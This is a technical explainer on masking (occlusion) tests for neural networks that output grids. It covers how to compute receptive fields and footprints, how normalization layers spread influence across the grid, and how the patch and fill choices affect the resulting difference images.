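# Masking tests for whether a neural network uses distant parts of its input, and how to read the difference images

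## What the masking test measures

A masking test, also called an occlusion test, checks whether a neural network uses a particular part of its input. The tester overwrites that part, runs the network again and compares the two outputs. Researchers have used this test on image classifiers since 2013. It also works on networks that output a grid of values, such as a forecast map or a label for every pixel of a photograph. For these networks, the test gives more information because it shows where the output changed as well as by how much.

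Suppose a network takes a field of 64 by 64 values, say the temperature across a metal plate, and returns another field of 64 by 64 values, the temperature one minute later. The tester runs it on the field as it stands. Next the tester chooses a patch, the small region whose values will change: here 8 by 8 cells near the left edge. The values that go into the patch are the fill, for instance the average temperature of the plate. The other 4,032 cells stay as they were. The tester runs the same network on this masked input and subtracts the second output from the first, cell by cell. The result is a difference image:

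D(q) = f(x)(q) − f(x masked)(q)

Here f is the network, x is the original input and q is any position in the output. D is positive where the patch raised the output and negative where it lowered it. Both readings are relative to the fill, so comparing a hot patch with an average one gives a different image from comparing it with a cold one. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among the input features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every such method makes assumptions. They want researchers to report these, including the choice of reference, which in a masking test is the fill.

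Two runs on the same unmasked input can give slightly different outputs, and the difference between them is the noise floor. The reach of a patch is the greatest distance from the patch at which masking it changes the output by more than the noise floor. If the change exceeds the noise floor up to 20 cells from the patch but no farther, the reach is 20 cells.

People run the test to check whether a network lacks a distant dependence it should have, or has one it shouldn't. A network that predicts waves, for example, has to connect the place where a wave starts to the place where it arrives. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Can Data-Driven Dynamics Reveal Hidden Physics?*, checked this with gradients instead of masks and found that the network with the lower error (2.77% against 3.00%) had the less faithful pattern of dependence, a fault that an error score would not have exposed. For weather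 models, the concern at first was dependence that shouldn't exist. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, expected a local disturbance to produce an immediate global response, but saw it spread in a physically realistic way. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) has since reported that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, the growth of tiny initial differences into large ones, so a realistic response to a sizeable disturbance does not guarantee a realistic response to a minute one.

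In other cases, the network depends on distant input when it shouldn't. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) erased cars from street photographs, and a network that labels every pixel then made mistakes about the road and the sidewalk. Such a network can make the same mistakes on a street that has no cars.

### How influence travels through a network

Most networks for gridded data use convolution. A kernel, a small array of learned weights, slides over the grid, and at each position the layer multiplies the values under the kernel by the weights and adds them up. For example, with the one-dimensional kernel (¼, ½, ¼) and the input 0, 0, 4, 8, 4, 0, 0, replacing the 8 with 0 changes the output by 4 at the middle cell and by 2 at each neighbour. The difference image, which shows the size of the change at each cell, is therefore 0, 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, 0. A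 second layer with the same kernel turns it into 0, 0.5, 2, 3, 2, 0.5, 0. The change now reaches one cell further on each side and is weakest at the outermost cells it reaches.

In a linear network like the one in that example, D depends only on what changed inside the patch. Real networks put a nonlinear step between convolutions, usually one that sets negative values to zero. If the surrounding input already makes a unit's value strongly negative before this step, the unit may still output zero after the patch is masked, so the change doesn't pass through it. How far the change spreads can therefore vary between inputs, even with the same patch and fill.

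Stride is the number of cells the kernel moves at each step. With a stride of 2, the output grid has half as many cells in each direction, and one step on it covers two cells of the input grid. Pooling also shrinks the grid, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The classifier in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) begins with a 7 by 7 kernel at stride 2 and then pools at stride 2, which reduces a 224 by 224 image to a 55 by 55 grid. Moving one cell on that grid means moving four pixels in the image.

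Padding adds a border of extra values, often zeros, around the grid so that the output stays the same size as the input. Without it, a 3 by 3 kernel turns a 64 by 64 grid into a 62 by 62 one, because the kernel can't extend past the edge. Some physical models use circular padding, which copies values from the opposite edge, as *Extrapolating Phase-Field Simulations in Space and Time with Purely Convolutional Architectures* (2025) does. This makes the left and right edges neighbours, so the patch near the left edge of the metal plate could change the output at the far right by a very short route. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) works through the combinations of stride and padding.

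An encoder-decoder network shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it again. The best-known design is the U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox introduced for medical images in *U-Net* (2015). Its contracting path captures context, and its expanding path places features precisely. *Cost-Effective Active Learning for Melanoma Segmentation* (2017) describes the encoder's repeating pattern as two 3 by 3 convolutions followed by 2 by 2 pooling with stride 2. The decoder enlarges the grid and joins it to the encoder's grid from the same level, so that fine detail can skip the coarse levels. Three poolings reduce a 64 by 64 field to 8 by 8. At that level a 3 by 3 kernel covers at least 24 input cells along each axis, so one layer can span a distance that would take many layers at full size.

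U-Nets are now widely used as fast substitutes for physical simulation, and anyone testing one has to check what its output represents. The U-Net in *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics* (2026) returns the change in a field between one time step and the next, which is added to the current field to give the forecast. Subtracting the forecasts from the original and masked inputs will therefore show a strong difference inside the patch even if the network predicts no change, because the fill carries over into the masked forecast. Subtracting the two predicted changes instead avoids this.

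Unlike a convolution, an attention layer forms a weighted average over all positions for each position, with weights computed from the values there. One layer can therefore connect any two cells, however far apart. Designers sometimes put attention at the coarsest level of a U-Net for this purpose, as in the phase-field model just mentioned.

### Difference images and occlusion maps

People often confuse the difference image with the occlusion map, which is older. Zeiler and Fergus made the first occlusion map to find out whether a classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image, ran the classifier at every position, and plotted the probability of the correct class against the square's position. In a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label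 became "tennis ball" when a nearby ball was still visible.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) writes the method as R_i = f(x) − f(x ⊙ (1 − m_i)), where m_i marks the i-th patch and ⊙ multiplies cell by cell, so that the patch becomes zero. The subtraction is the same as in a difference image, but f returns a single number here, and repeating the calculation for each patch produces the picture. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) warns that the colour at a region shows the result when that region is hidden.

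D(p, q) is the change at output position q when the patch sits at input position p. These values form a table with a row for each p and a column for each q. A difference image is one row, which shows the changes across the whole output for a fixed patch position. An occlusion map for one output cell is one column. A classifier with a single score has only one column, so its users never had to distinguish difference images from occlusion maps.

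| | Difference image | Occlusion map |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | stays in one place | moves across the input |
| Recorded at each run | the whole output grid | one score |
| A position in the picture is | a place in the output | a place in the input |
| Question | Where does this region's influence go? | Which regions does this score depend on? |

Confusing a difference image with an occlusion map can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a network forecasts smoke in a wind blowing east. If we mask one patch of the input, the difference image shows a smear to the east of the patch, where the smoke would have gone. If we instead choose one output cell and slide the masked patch across the input, the occlusion map shows a sensitive area to the west of the cell, where the smoke comes from. Someone who read the difference image as an occlusion map would wrongly conclude that the forecast depends on air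 downwind.

A difference image also needs only two runs of the network. An occlusion map needs one run per patch position, as Fleuret points out in his course slides, *Visualizing the processing in the input*. An 8 by 8 patch that moves one cell at a time has 57 × 57 = 3,249 positions on a 64 by 64 grid.

An occlusion map also depends on which score is measured. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, the strongest feature map in the network's fifth layer responded to the lettering on a car, while the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In a separate experiment, they hid the same part of the face in five pictures of dogs and subtracted the whole array of masked features from the original array. They then reduced each comparison to a measure of how consistently the signs agreed, and did not plot the differences by position.

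Work on gridded outputs came a little later. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, classified occlusion as a black-box method and noted that their software applied equally to pixel labelling and depth prediction. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, fixed a region of the output and searched for the smallest part of the input that would preserve the prediction there, which is still a question about the columns of the table above.

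### Can, does and needs

"The network uses distant input" can mean that the architecture is able to carry information that far (*can*), that the trained network responds to distant input (*does*), or that the network's accuracy depends on it (*needs*). A masking test measures whether the trained network responds to distant input.

A network's layers determine, before any training, whether information can travel from one place to another. The theoretical receptive field is the input region that the architecture allows to affect one output position, and the footprint is the output region that it allows one patch to affect. For plain convolutions, both can be calculated from kernel sizes and strides, but this calculation misses some routes. Many networks contain normalization layers, which subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation. If a layer computes these statistics across the whole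 grid of the current input, every position affects every other. Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Spooky Action at a Distance*, found that this let a convolutional network work out positions far beyond its receptive field.

Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, measured how much such a route can improve accuracy. The task was to label each of 4,096 positions in a sequence where the label rarely switched. By a conservative calculation, a predictor confined to 9 positions would be right 54.8% of the time. A network whose convolutions spanned 9 positions, but whose normalization spanned the whole sequence, reached 96.7%. The best possible accuracy using the whole sequence was 97.6%.

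The existence of a route is weak evidence that the network learned to use it. *Whole-Piece Training for Symbolic Music Language Models via Full-Horizon Compressed Recurrence* (2026) makes this point for models of written music, where a long available context does not imply that the model uses the distant part. A difference image can provide direct evidence of use. One clear case of D exceeding the noise floor 20 cells from the patch is enough to establish that the trained network responds at that distance.

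A blank difference image is weaker evidence, because masking can fail to reveal a real dependence. Suppose a layer takes the larger of two values, both of them 5, and the tester sets one to 0. The output is still 5, but if the other value had been 2, the output would have dropped to 2. Influence that arrives through normalization is also easy to miss with a small patch, which disturbs only a few of the distant positions. In one of Tian's layers, the effect of any single distant position was about 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the effect of the position itself, although the combined weight of all the distant positions equaled that of the direct route.

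Whether a network needs distant input depends on whether its error grows without it, and D can't show this because its formula doesn't include the true values. Suppose the true temperature at some cell is 3.2, the original output is 3.0 and the masked output is 3.4. D is −0.4, a large response, but the error is 0.2 in both cases. To measure the effect on accuracy, the tester must compare both outputs with the true values, and must also decide what "without the distant input" means. The tester can remove access to that input from a trained network or train a new network that never had it. Tian did both on simulated genetic data, using the layers that extend a network's span. Deleting those layers from the trained network lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points. Training a new network without them lowered it by 4, because the new network got most of the same information through its normalization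 layers.

Even retraining leaves an ambiguity. In *Spatial Context or Memory?*, Kong (2026) studied networks that forecast a physical field from scattered, noisy sensors, and argues that when a model with a wide view beats one with a narrow view, the narrow one may lack information or may simply have trained badly. To separate the two explanations, Kong used a simple simulated field for which the best possible forecast has an exact formula. In that field, withholding every sensor more than one grid point away raised the error by up to 11% of the target's variance. With one snapshot of the sensors, a forecaster needed those up to eight grid points away to bring its error within 0.1% of the target's variance of the lowest possible error, but with two snapshots it needed only those up to four. Earlier readings from nearer sensors supplied the information that had come from the farther ones,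 yet a network given both snapshots might still respond to the farther sensors when a tester masks them.

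## Calculating how far a patch can influence the output

Before running a masking test, the tester can work out from the network's layers how far a patch could possibly change the output. The calculation begins with the theoretical receptive field. Its width along one axis is

r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) × (s_1 × s_2 × … × s_(l−1))

The sum runs over the layers, where k_l is the kernel width of layer l and s_l is its stride. Each kernel adds k_l − 1 cells to the width. The formula multiplies this number by the earlier strides because, after a layer with stride 2, neighbouring cells are two input cells apart. The first layer has no earlier strides, so its multiplier is 1. In *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Araujo, Norris and Sim derived this formula for networks with a single path from input to output.

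In a stack of five convolutions, each 3 wide with stride 1, every layer adds 2 cells to the receptive field, so r = 1 + 5 × 2 = 11. An output cell depends on the input cell at its own position and five more on either side. In a stack of four 3-wide convolutions where only the second has stride 2, the first and second layers add 2 cells each, because a layer's stride affects only the layers after it. The third and fourth add 4 each, so r = 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 13, which is wider than the five-layer stack's receptive field.

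Pooling layers go into the formula like convolutions, with the pooling window as k. For a dilated convolution, which leaves gaps between the cells it reads, k is the full span, so a 3-wide kernel that reads every fourth cell has k = 9. The number of channels (the separate arrays of features a layer produces) does not affect the receptive field. *IDSD* (2026), which describes a method for splitting a signal into components, varied the number of channels in its U-Net from 32 to 256 while the receptive field stayed the same.

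Published values of r need some care because "effective receptive field" has two meanings. Le and Borji (2017) give the same formula in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* and use the term for its result. Most authors use it for the smaller region that matters in practice. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that this region fills only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field.

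### Counting the layers of a U-Net

For a U-Net, the calculation also has to include upsampling, which enlarges the grid in the decoder, and skip connections, which join the decoder's grids to the encoder's. Doubling the grid halves the distance between neighbouring cells and therefore the multiplier for later layers. Upsampling adds width only if it blends several coarse cells, so interpolating between two coarse cells counts as a 2-wide kernel, while copying each coarse cell into two adds nothing.

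A small U-Net with one pooling step applies two 3-wide convolutions, pools by 2 and applies two more convolutions on the coarse grid. It then copies the result back to full size, joins it to the earlier fine grid and applies a last pair of convolutions. The first pair adds 4 cells to the initial 1, the pooling adds 1, the coarse pair adds 8 and the last pair adds 4, so r = 18. The route through the skip connection bypasses the coarse grid and has r = 9.

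When a network has several routes from input to output, the usual convention is to use the one that expands the receptive field most, according to *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022). This works if all the routes are centred on the same input cells. Araujo and colleagues give an example of misaligned routes in which one output uses 6 input cells and the next uses 5. In *Demystifying the Effect of Receptive Field Size in U-Net Models* (2024), Loos, Pardasani and Awasthi avoid the problem by tracking the outermost input cells that can affect each position, layer by layer, and keeping the outermost limits of both routes where two join. They report a receptive field of 204 cells for a U-Net with four poolings and 3-wide kernels.

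Some published receptive field figures cover only the encoder. *DR-net-Mamba* (Morel, Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues, 2026) gives 542 samples, or about 1.5 seconds, for a U-Net that removes noise from heart recordings. Its layer-by-layer table stops at the coarsest level, where neighbouring cells are 20 samples apart. The decoder then interpolates between those cells, which by itself widens the field further. In the small U-Net above, counting only the encoder and the coarse level would give 14 instead of 18, and a tester who used 14 could mistake a legitimate response for a bug.

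### From receptive field to footprint

A masking test changes a patch of the input, so the tester needs to know which outputs that patch can affect, rather than the receptive field of one output. If every layer has stride 1 and an odd kernel width, the patch can affect outputs up to (r − 1)/2 cells beyond each side, where r is the width of the receptive field. A patch p cells wide can therefore change outputs over p + r − 1 positions. With r = 11, a patch 8 cells wide can change outputs over 8 + 11 − 1 = 18 positions.

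On the 64 by 64 metal plate, an 8 by 8 patch well away from the edges can change at most 18 × 18 = 324 of the 4,096 outputs. The other 92% of the difference image must be blank to within the noise floor, because the network computes those outputs from the same numbers in both runs. Any larger difference there points to an error in the code or an operation that the formula left out. For example, the masking code may have swapped rows and columns, or a preprocessing step may have rescaled each input by its own average.

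The check is stricter on a larger grid. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution* (Lan, Zeng et al., 2025) trained a network with r = 35 to predict how crystal grains grow on a 256 by 256 grid. An 8 by 8 patch could change a 42 by 42 square of outputs, less than 3% of the total. The network uses circular padding, so a square that crosses an edge continues on the opposite side.

When the network has strides, the tester should find the leftmost and rightmost inputs that each output depends on, then mark every output whose range overlaps the patch. In the four-layer example with r = 13 and one cell of padding on each side at every layer, output j depends on inputs 2j − 6 to 2j + 6. A patch covering inputs 20 to 27 can therefore change outputs 7 to 16, ten positions on the smaller output grid.

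The size of a footprint can also depend on where the patch starts. Le and Borji, who call the footprint of a single cell its "projective field", show that with a 5-wide kernel and stride 2, some input cells affect three outputs along an axis and others only two. In the small U-Net, an 8-wide patch that lines up with the pooling blocks can change 24 outputs. If the patch starts one cell later, it touches five blocks instead of four and can change 26. The stride-1 rule would incorrectly give 25 in both cases.

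This dependence on position matters most when it matters whether influence travels forwards or backwards in time. In *Diffusion Buffer for Online Generative Speech Enhancement*, Lay, Makarov and colleagues (2025) wanted to clean up speech as it arrived, so each output frame had to depend on as few later frames as possible. Without its global layers, their original U-Net had r = 200, so each output had to wait for about 100 later frames, or 1.6 seconds. They redesigned the network so that influence could travel backwards in time only within a block, whose length equals the product of the strides. With blocks of 16 frames, masking the last frame of a block can change the 15 outputs before it, but masking the first frame can't change any earlier output.

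### Operations that make the footprint global

The formula assumes that every layer combines only nearby cells. Several common operations combine cells from across the whole grid, and a single one can extend the footprint to every output.

Attention layers can let a patch influence distant parts of the output. The attention gates in the Attention U-Net do not add this ability. They compute a weight for each position from the features there and multiply those features by it, which Loos and colleagues show leaves the receptive field unchanged. Global pooling reduces the whole grid to one number per channel. If the network then uses that number at every position, masking a patch can change the output everywhere.

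A Fourier layer rewrites the grid as a sum of waves, adjusts the strength of each wave and converts the result back. Each wave spans the whole grid, so changing one cell can alter every wave and therefore the whole output. The same is true if the data is converted before it enters the network. The U-Net in *IDSD* receives the spectrum of a signal and slides its kernels along the frequency axis, so its receptive field is a range of frequencies. Masking a short stretch of the original signal can change the whole spectrum, and so the output at every moment.

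Recurrent layers can have a similar effect. Morel and colleagues put three Mamba blocks, which pass a running summary along the sequence, at the coarsest level of their U-Net. This extended the network's span from a few seconds at most to the whole recording. If such a layer runs in only one direction, it carries influence only that way, and the surrounding convolutions set the limit in the other direction.

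Normalization is the easiest of these operations to overlook, because its formula seems to treat each cell separately:

y = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The footprint depends on which values the layer uses to compute μ and σ.

| Normalization layer | Source of μ and σ | Effect on the footprint |
|---|---|---|
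| Batch, in evaluation mode | averages saved during training | none |
| Batch, in training mode | all positions of all inputs in the current batch | extends it to the whole grid |
| Instance | one channel, all positions of the current input | extends it to the whole grid |
| Group | several channels, all positions of the current input | extends it to the whole grid |
| Layer, as transformers usually apply it | all channels at a single position | none |

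Some convolutional networks apply layer normalization across all positions, which makes it global. The tester therefore has to check which dimensions a layer averages over rather than rely on its name.

Suppose a 16 by 16 patch sits on a 256 by 256 grid just before an instance normalization layer. The patch covers 256 of 65,536 cells, or 0.39%. Raising all its values by 3 standard deviations raises the grid's mean by 0.0039 × 3, or about 0.012 standard deviations. The layer subtracts this mean from every cell, so each cell outside the patch shifts by that amount, however far away it is.

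The standard deviation σ also rises, by about 1.7% if the patch's values were typical of the grid beforehand, and this pulls every value towards the mean. D is about 0.012 for a cell that started at the mean and about 0.046 for one that started 2 standard deviations above it. Directly after this layer, the difference image outside the patch is therefore a faint copy of the grid, and it doesn't fade with distance from the patch. The effect is stronger on a smaller grid. An 8 by 8 patch covers 1.6% of a 64 by 64 grid, and the same change in its values shifts the mean by 0.047.

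These shifts are small but far larger than the rounding errors in a typical network, so a tester who looked only for differences above the noise floor would find that the reach was the whole grid. The effect also matters in practice. Buglakova, Archit and colleagues (2025), in *Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization*, studied U-Nets that label microscope images too large to process in one piece. They ran each network on two overlapping tiles and compared the predictions in the shared region, leaving out the cells too close to a tile's edge. With saved statistics, the two predictions matched exactly. With instance normalization, the median mismatch for object boundaries was 0.05 to 0.16 across three datasets, on a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (no overlap). Rescaling each tile's brightness separately before running an otherwise local network produced mismatches of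 0.01 to 0.09.

### Holding the normalization statistics fixed

A simple control separates influence that travels through normalization from influence that travels through the other layers. It reuses the statistics from the unmasked run:

1. Run the network on the original input and record μ and σ at every normalization layer, for each channel or group.
2. Run it on the original input again with the recorded values in place of newly computed ones. The output should match the first run to within the noise floor. If it doesn't, the code has missed a layer or stored the values wrongly.
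3. Run it on the masked input with the same recorded values, and subtract this output from the original one.

Normalization now treats each position separately, so the footprint shrinks to what the remaining layers allow. If those layers are all convolutions and pooling, the new difference image must be blank outside the calculated band. If the ordinary difference image covers the whole grid but the new one stays within the band, all the influence beyond the band passed through the normalization statistics.

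Using normalization statistics from the unmasked run leaves the original output unchanged. Many software libraries can instead use averages saved during training, but if a network normally computes its statistics from each input, this changes the unmasked output too, and the test then measures a different network. When Buglakova and colleagues switched a U-Net with batch normalization to saved averages, its score for overlap with the true cell boundaries fell from 0.75 to 0.49.

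Influence that disappears under this control is still real, as Tian's results showed. But a mean and a standard deviation carry little information about where a change happened, since moving a bright patch from one corner of the grid to another barely changes either. A network can therefore use this route to respond to the overall brightness of a distant region far more easily than to the shape of an object in it.

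The two difference images can also have different values inside the band, because masking changes the statistics there too. Subtracting one image from the other gives only a rough picture of what normalization contributed, because later nonlinear layers can make the combined effect of two changes larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

### Checking the calculation numerically

The layers of a large network are easy to miscount, so the tester should check the footprint by running a copy of the network. In the copy, the tester sets every convolution weight to 1 and every added constant to 0, and switches off normalization and any other global operation. The tester then feeds in a grid of zeros with ones in the patch, and reads the output before any final function that squeezes it into a fixed range. The nonzero cells form the footprint. For five 3-wide convolutions and an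 8-wide patch, the footprint should span 18 cells along each axis.

Trained weights are less suitable for this check because positive and negative weights can cancel, and a nonlinear layer can block a change on one input that it would pass on another. Contributions at the edge of the footprint can also be too small to detect. With the kernel (¼, ½, ¼), the outermost cell receives 1/1,024 of a change after five layers and about 10⁻¹⁸ of it after thirty, which rounding will hide if the output is near 1. If the network has strides, the tester should repeat the check with the patch at each starting position within a block.

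Lay and colleagues also checked their redesigned network by working backward from its outputs. They used backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, to find which inputs could affect each output. The same cautions apply here, because a gradient of zero on one input doesn't prove that there is no connection.

Another check uses the trained network unchanged. In *Exact Tile-Based Segmentation Inference for Images Larger than GPU Memory*, Majurski and Bajcsy process large images in tiles, each with a border half as wide as the receptive field, which lets the tiles reproduce the output for the whole image. A tester can crop the input in the same way and compare the middle of the cropped output with the same region of the full output. The crop has to start at a multiple of the total stride, or the pooling blocks will fall in different places. If the two outputs differ,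 either r is too small or the network contains a global operation.

These checks help locate a fault. If the copy with weights of 1 produces a larger footprint than calculated, the calculation has missed a layer. If the copy's footprint matches the calculated one but the real difference image, made with statistics held fixed, extends beyond the band, the cause may be a remaining global operation or a mistake in the masking code.

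### When the footprint covers the whole grid

Every pixel of an image can affect every output only if the network's receptive field is about twice as wide as the image, as Glaszner and Zach (2025) point out in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. They compared U-Nets of different depths on medical images 320 pixels wide, with receptive fields of 49, 143, 331 and more than 640 pixels. The 331-pixel field is wider than the image, but it extends only about 165 pixels to each side of an output. An output at the centre can therefore depend on the whole image, but masking a patch at the left edge can't change anything at the right edge.

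If the footprint covers the whole grid, the calculation no longer predicts any blank regions, but it still helps in interpreting those that appear. The architecture allows a response anywhere inside the footprint, so a blank region there is evidence about the trained network and the particular input, patch and fill. A region outside a smaller footprint would be blank whatever the network had learned.

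The calculation still applies to the layers before the first global operation, where any change must stay within the band those layers allow. The tester can therefore check the masking code even in a network with attention, by subtracting the internal values just before that operation instead of the final outputs. If attention is the only global operation, any change beyond the band that the other layers allow must have passed through attention.

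The strides can also explain patterns in the image. Buglakova and colleagues tested a network that divides its input into blocks 16 cells wide and applies attention between them. The averaged gradients for a central output showed a clear pattern of squares, because the network shrinks the grid by a factor of 16 and then enlarges it again. Attention allowed every block to affect that output, but only the three central blocks had a large effect.

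## Choosing the patch and what to put in it

The footprint sets the outer limit of a difference image. Within that limit, a poor choice of patch, or of the values that fill it, can hide a real dependence or create a false one. The tester has to choose the patch's size, shape and position, the channels to mask, the number of inputs to test and the fill values.

### Size, shape and position

A single-cell patch gives the most exact distance but often no visible response. In *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding*, Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues (2021) judged that one pixel had a negligible effect on their classifiers, so they masked larger regions. Suppose that changing any one cell by one unit moves a distant output by 0.00001, and that the noise floor is 0.0001. An 8 by 8 patch changes 64 cells. If their effects all have the same sign,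 the output moves by 0.00064, which is easy to detect. If the signs vary at random, the typical total is only √64 = 8 times the single effect, or 0.00008, which is below the noise floor.

A large patch makes the distance less certain. If an output responds 20 cells from the nearest column of an 8-wide patch, the cell responsible could be anywhere from 20 to 27 cells away along that axis. With a 32-wide patch, it could be up to 51 cells away. A tester can start with a patch large enough to produce a clear response, then split it and test each part. If no part produces a response alone, the tester still knows the network uses the region but can't narrow the source down further than the original patch.

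Squares are the usual shape because they fit the grid, but rings are better for measuring dependence by distance. Jacobs and colleagues used them on two networks that look for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or a ring. Each image was 100 pixels wide, with the candidate galaxy at the centre and 0.263 arcseconds of sky per pixel. The researchers set a ring of pixels to zero, recorded the score for the correct class, and repeated this with radii from 0 to 50 pixels. The largest effect came from hiding the band between 1.3 and 2.1 arcseconds, which cut accuracy on simulated lenses to about 75%. That is where the arcs of a typical lens appear. Hiding a ring made no difference to the scores of ordinary galaxies at any radius. (The paper gives the ring's width as 5 pixels in one place and 3 in another, but the hidden band fits 3.)

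They also masked discs of growing radius, which shows the cumulative loss. One network's mean score for lenses fell from 0.85 with a 0.9-arcsecond disc to 0.12 with a 2-arcsecond disc. Most of the total loss therefore came between 0.9 and 2 arcseconds, in line with the ring test. This seems to conflict with Jacobs and colleagues' estimate that about 85% of the information this network used lay within 1 arcsecond.

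Anyone copying this design has to allow for the rings' different areas. A ring of width w and inner radius R covers π × w × (2R + w) cells. A 3-wide ring therefore hides about 120 cells at R = 5 and about 780 at R = 40, so a stronger response to an outer ring might come from its size alone. Area can't explain the lens result, because the response peaked at a small radius, but the fill might explain part of it. The sky far from a galaxy is mostly dark, so replacing it with zeros may have changed the input very little.

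If the network's output is a grid, the tester can centre the rings on one output cell and record how that cell changes. Like an occlusion map, this shows which parts of the input the cell uses, not which outputs a given input region affects.

The patch should start at a multiple of the network's total stride, so that the footprint is the same size each time. It should also be well away from the edges, unless the tester wants to study them. Within those limits, the tester should try places with different content, such as a storm and a calm stretch of sea on a weather map, because a network may pass on influence from one and not the other.

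### Channels and number of inputs

Many gridded inputs have several channels, such as temperature, pressure and wind at every cell of a weather map. Masking all the channels in a patch tests whether the network uses that location at all. Masking only one tests whether it uses that variable there, but can create combinations that never occur, such as hurricane winds at average pressure.

Networks can react strongly to such mismatches. In another test, Jacobs and colleagues multiplied each colour band of an image by its own random factor, which changed the colours without hiding anything. On a set with equal numbers of lenses and non-lenses, accuracy fell from about 100% to about 75% as the spread of the factors rose to 0.5. A response to one masked channel may therefore come from its mismatch with the others. Masking one channel can also miss a real dependence. For example, if temperatures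 at two neighbouring heights are nearly identical, masking only one may show no effect. It makes sense to mask all the measured channels first and then try them separately. Fixed channels, such as a map of land and sea, should usually stay as they are because they never varied in the network's training data.

Estimating the typical reach takes many inputs. If the tester tries 100 independent inputs and none responds, the true share that would respond could still be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper limit). If half of them respond, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Consecutive hours of the same weather aren't independent inputs. Fills with a random element also need several draws per input, because a single draw may happen to resemble the original.

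### How the fill changes the answer

If a network computes y = 2x and x = 0.1, replacing x with a fill value of 0 changes the output from 0.2 to 0, a difference of 0.2. A fill value of −1.5 changes the output to −3, a difference of 3.2, which is sixteen times as large even though the network and the input are the same.

For any linear network, the difference at one output is

D = Σ w_i × (x_i − c_i)

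where w_i is the weight that connects cell i of the patch to that output, x_i is the original value and c_i is the fill. If the region already matches the fill, D is zero however large the weights are. A tester who fills with the average temperature will find that regions of average temperature look unused.

Reporting the size of the input change alongside D makes this error easier to spot. In the example, dividing each difference by the change in x gives 0.2/0.1 = 2 and 3.2/1.6 = 2, which is the true weight both times. Dividing helps less in a real network, where the response need not be proportional to the change. It also magnifies noise when the change is tiny. Repeating the test with a second fill that is very different from the first is a better safeguard.

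| Fill | What it does to the patch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | removes all content | zero may be an extreme value, or the normal background |
| Dataset mean | removes all content | near-average regions look unused |
| Local mean | keeps the average level, removes detail | misses dependence on the level |
| Blur | keeps the broad pattern | misses dependence on that pattern |
| Added noise | keeps the original underneath | measures sensitivity to noise |
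| Patch from another sample | puts realistic content in its place | the network also responds to the new content |
| Inpainting | generates content to match the surroundings | may restore what the mask removed |

What a zero represents depends on when the masking happens. Many programs subtract the mean from the data before passing it to the network. Zeros inserted after that step fill the patch with the mean, while zeros inserted before it may be far outside the normal range. A block of zeros can also resemble the padding at a border.

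Sometimes zero is the natural choice. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) examined classifiers that read maps of defects on silicon wafers, where zero marks the background. Its test masks the cells that a heat map ranks as most important and measures how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. Zeros erase a defect completely, but blurring may leave enough of it for the classifier to recognize. Switching from zero to blur moved one network, Swin-Tiny, from the middle of the ranking of networks to the bottom.

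Blur and added noise can also mislead, because a network's output may barely change when a region is slightly disturbed, even if the network relies heavily on that region (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2023, *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*). A blank difference image made with either fill is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the patch.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared 11 fills in tests that rank methods for finding important pixels. The best method changed with the fill. They proved that this happens even for a linear model, so the problem doesn't come from the complexity of neural networks. With a zero fill, removing cell i changes the output by w_i × x_i, so the ranking favours methods that take the input's value into account. With random noise added to the cell, the average change depends on w_i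 alone, so the ranking favours methods based on the plain gradient. A zero fill therefore measures a cell's current contribution, while added noise measures the output's sensitivity to that cell. In the example above, x contributes only 0.2, but adding noise between 0 and 1 moves y by 1 on average.

### Reactions to the mask itself

A difference can also come from the network's response to the mask itself. For example, if a field has the value 20 everywhere, a kernel (−1, 1), which subtracts each cell from its right-hand neighbour, outputs zero throughout. Filling a patch with zeros changes the output to −20 at the patch's left edge and +20 at its right edge. Later layers can carry these false edges outward, and the difference image will then show a response at a distance even though the patch was no different from the rest of the field before masking.

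Networks can also respond to the shape of the mask, or to blank regions unlike anything in their training data. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, named the resulting distortion missingness bias and measured it on 10,000 photographs. They divided each photograph into 16 by 16 pixel patches and removed more and more of them. For ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, they painted the patches black. As they did so, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and with a quarter of the image masked they had little to do with the photograph.

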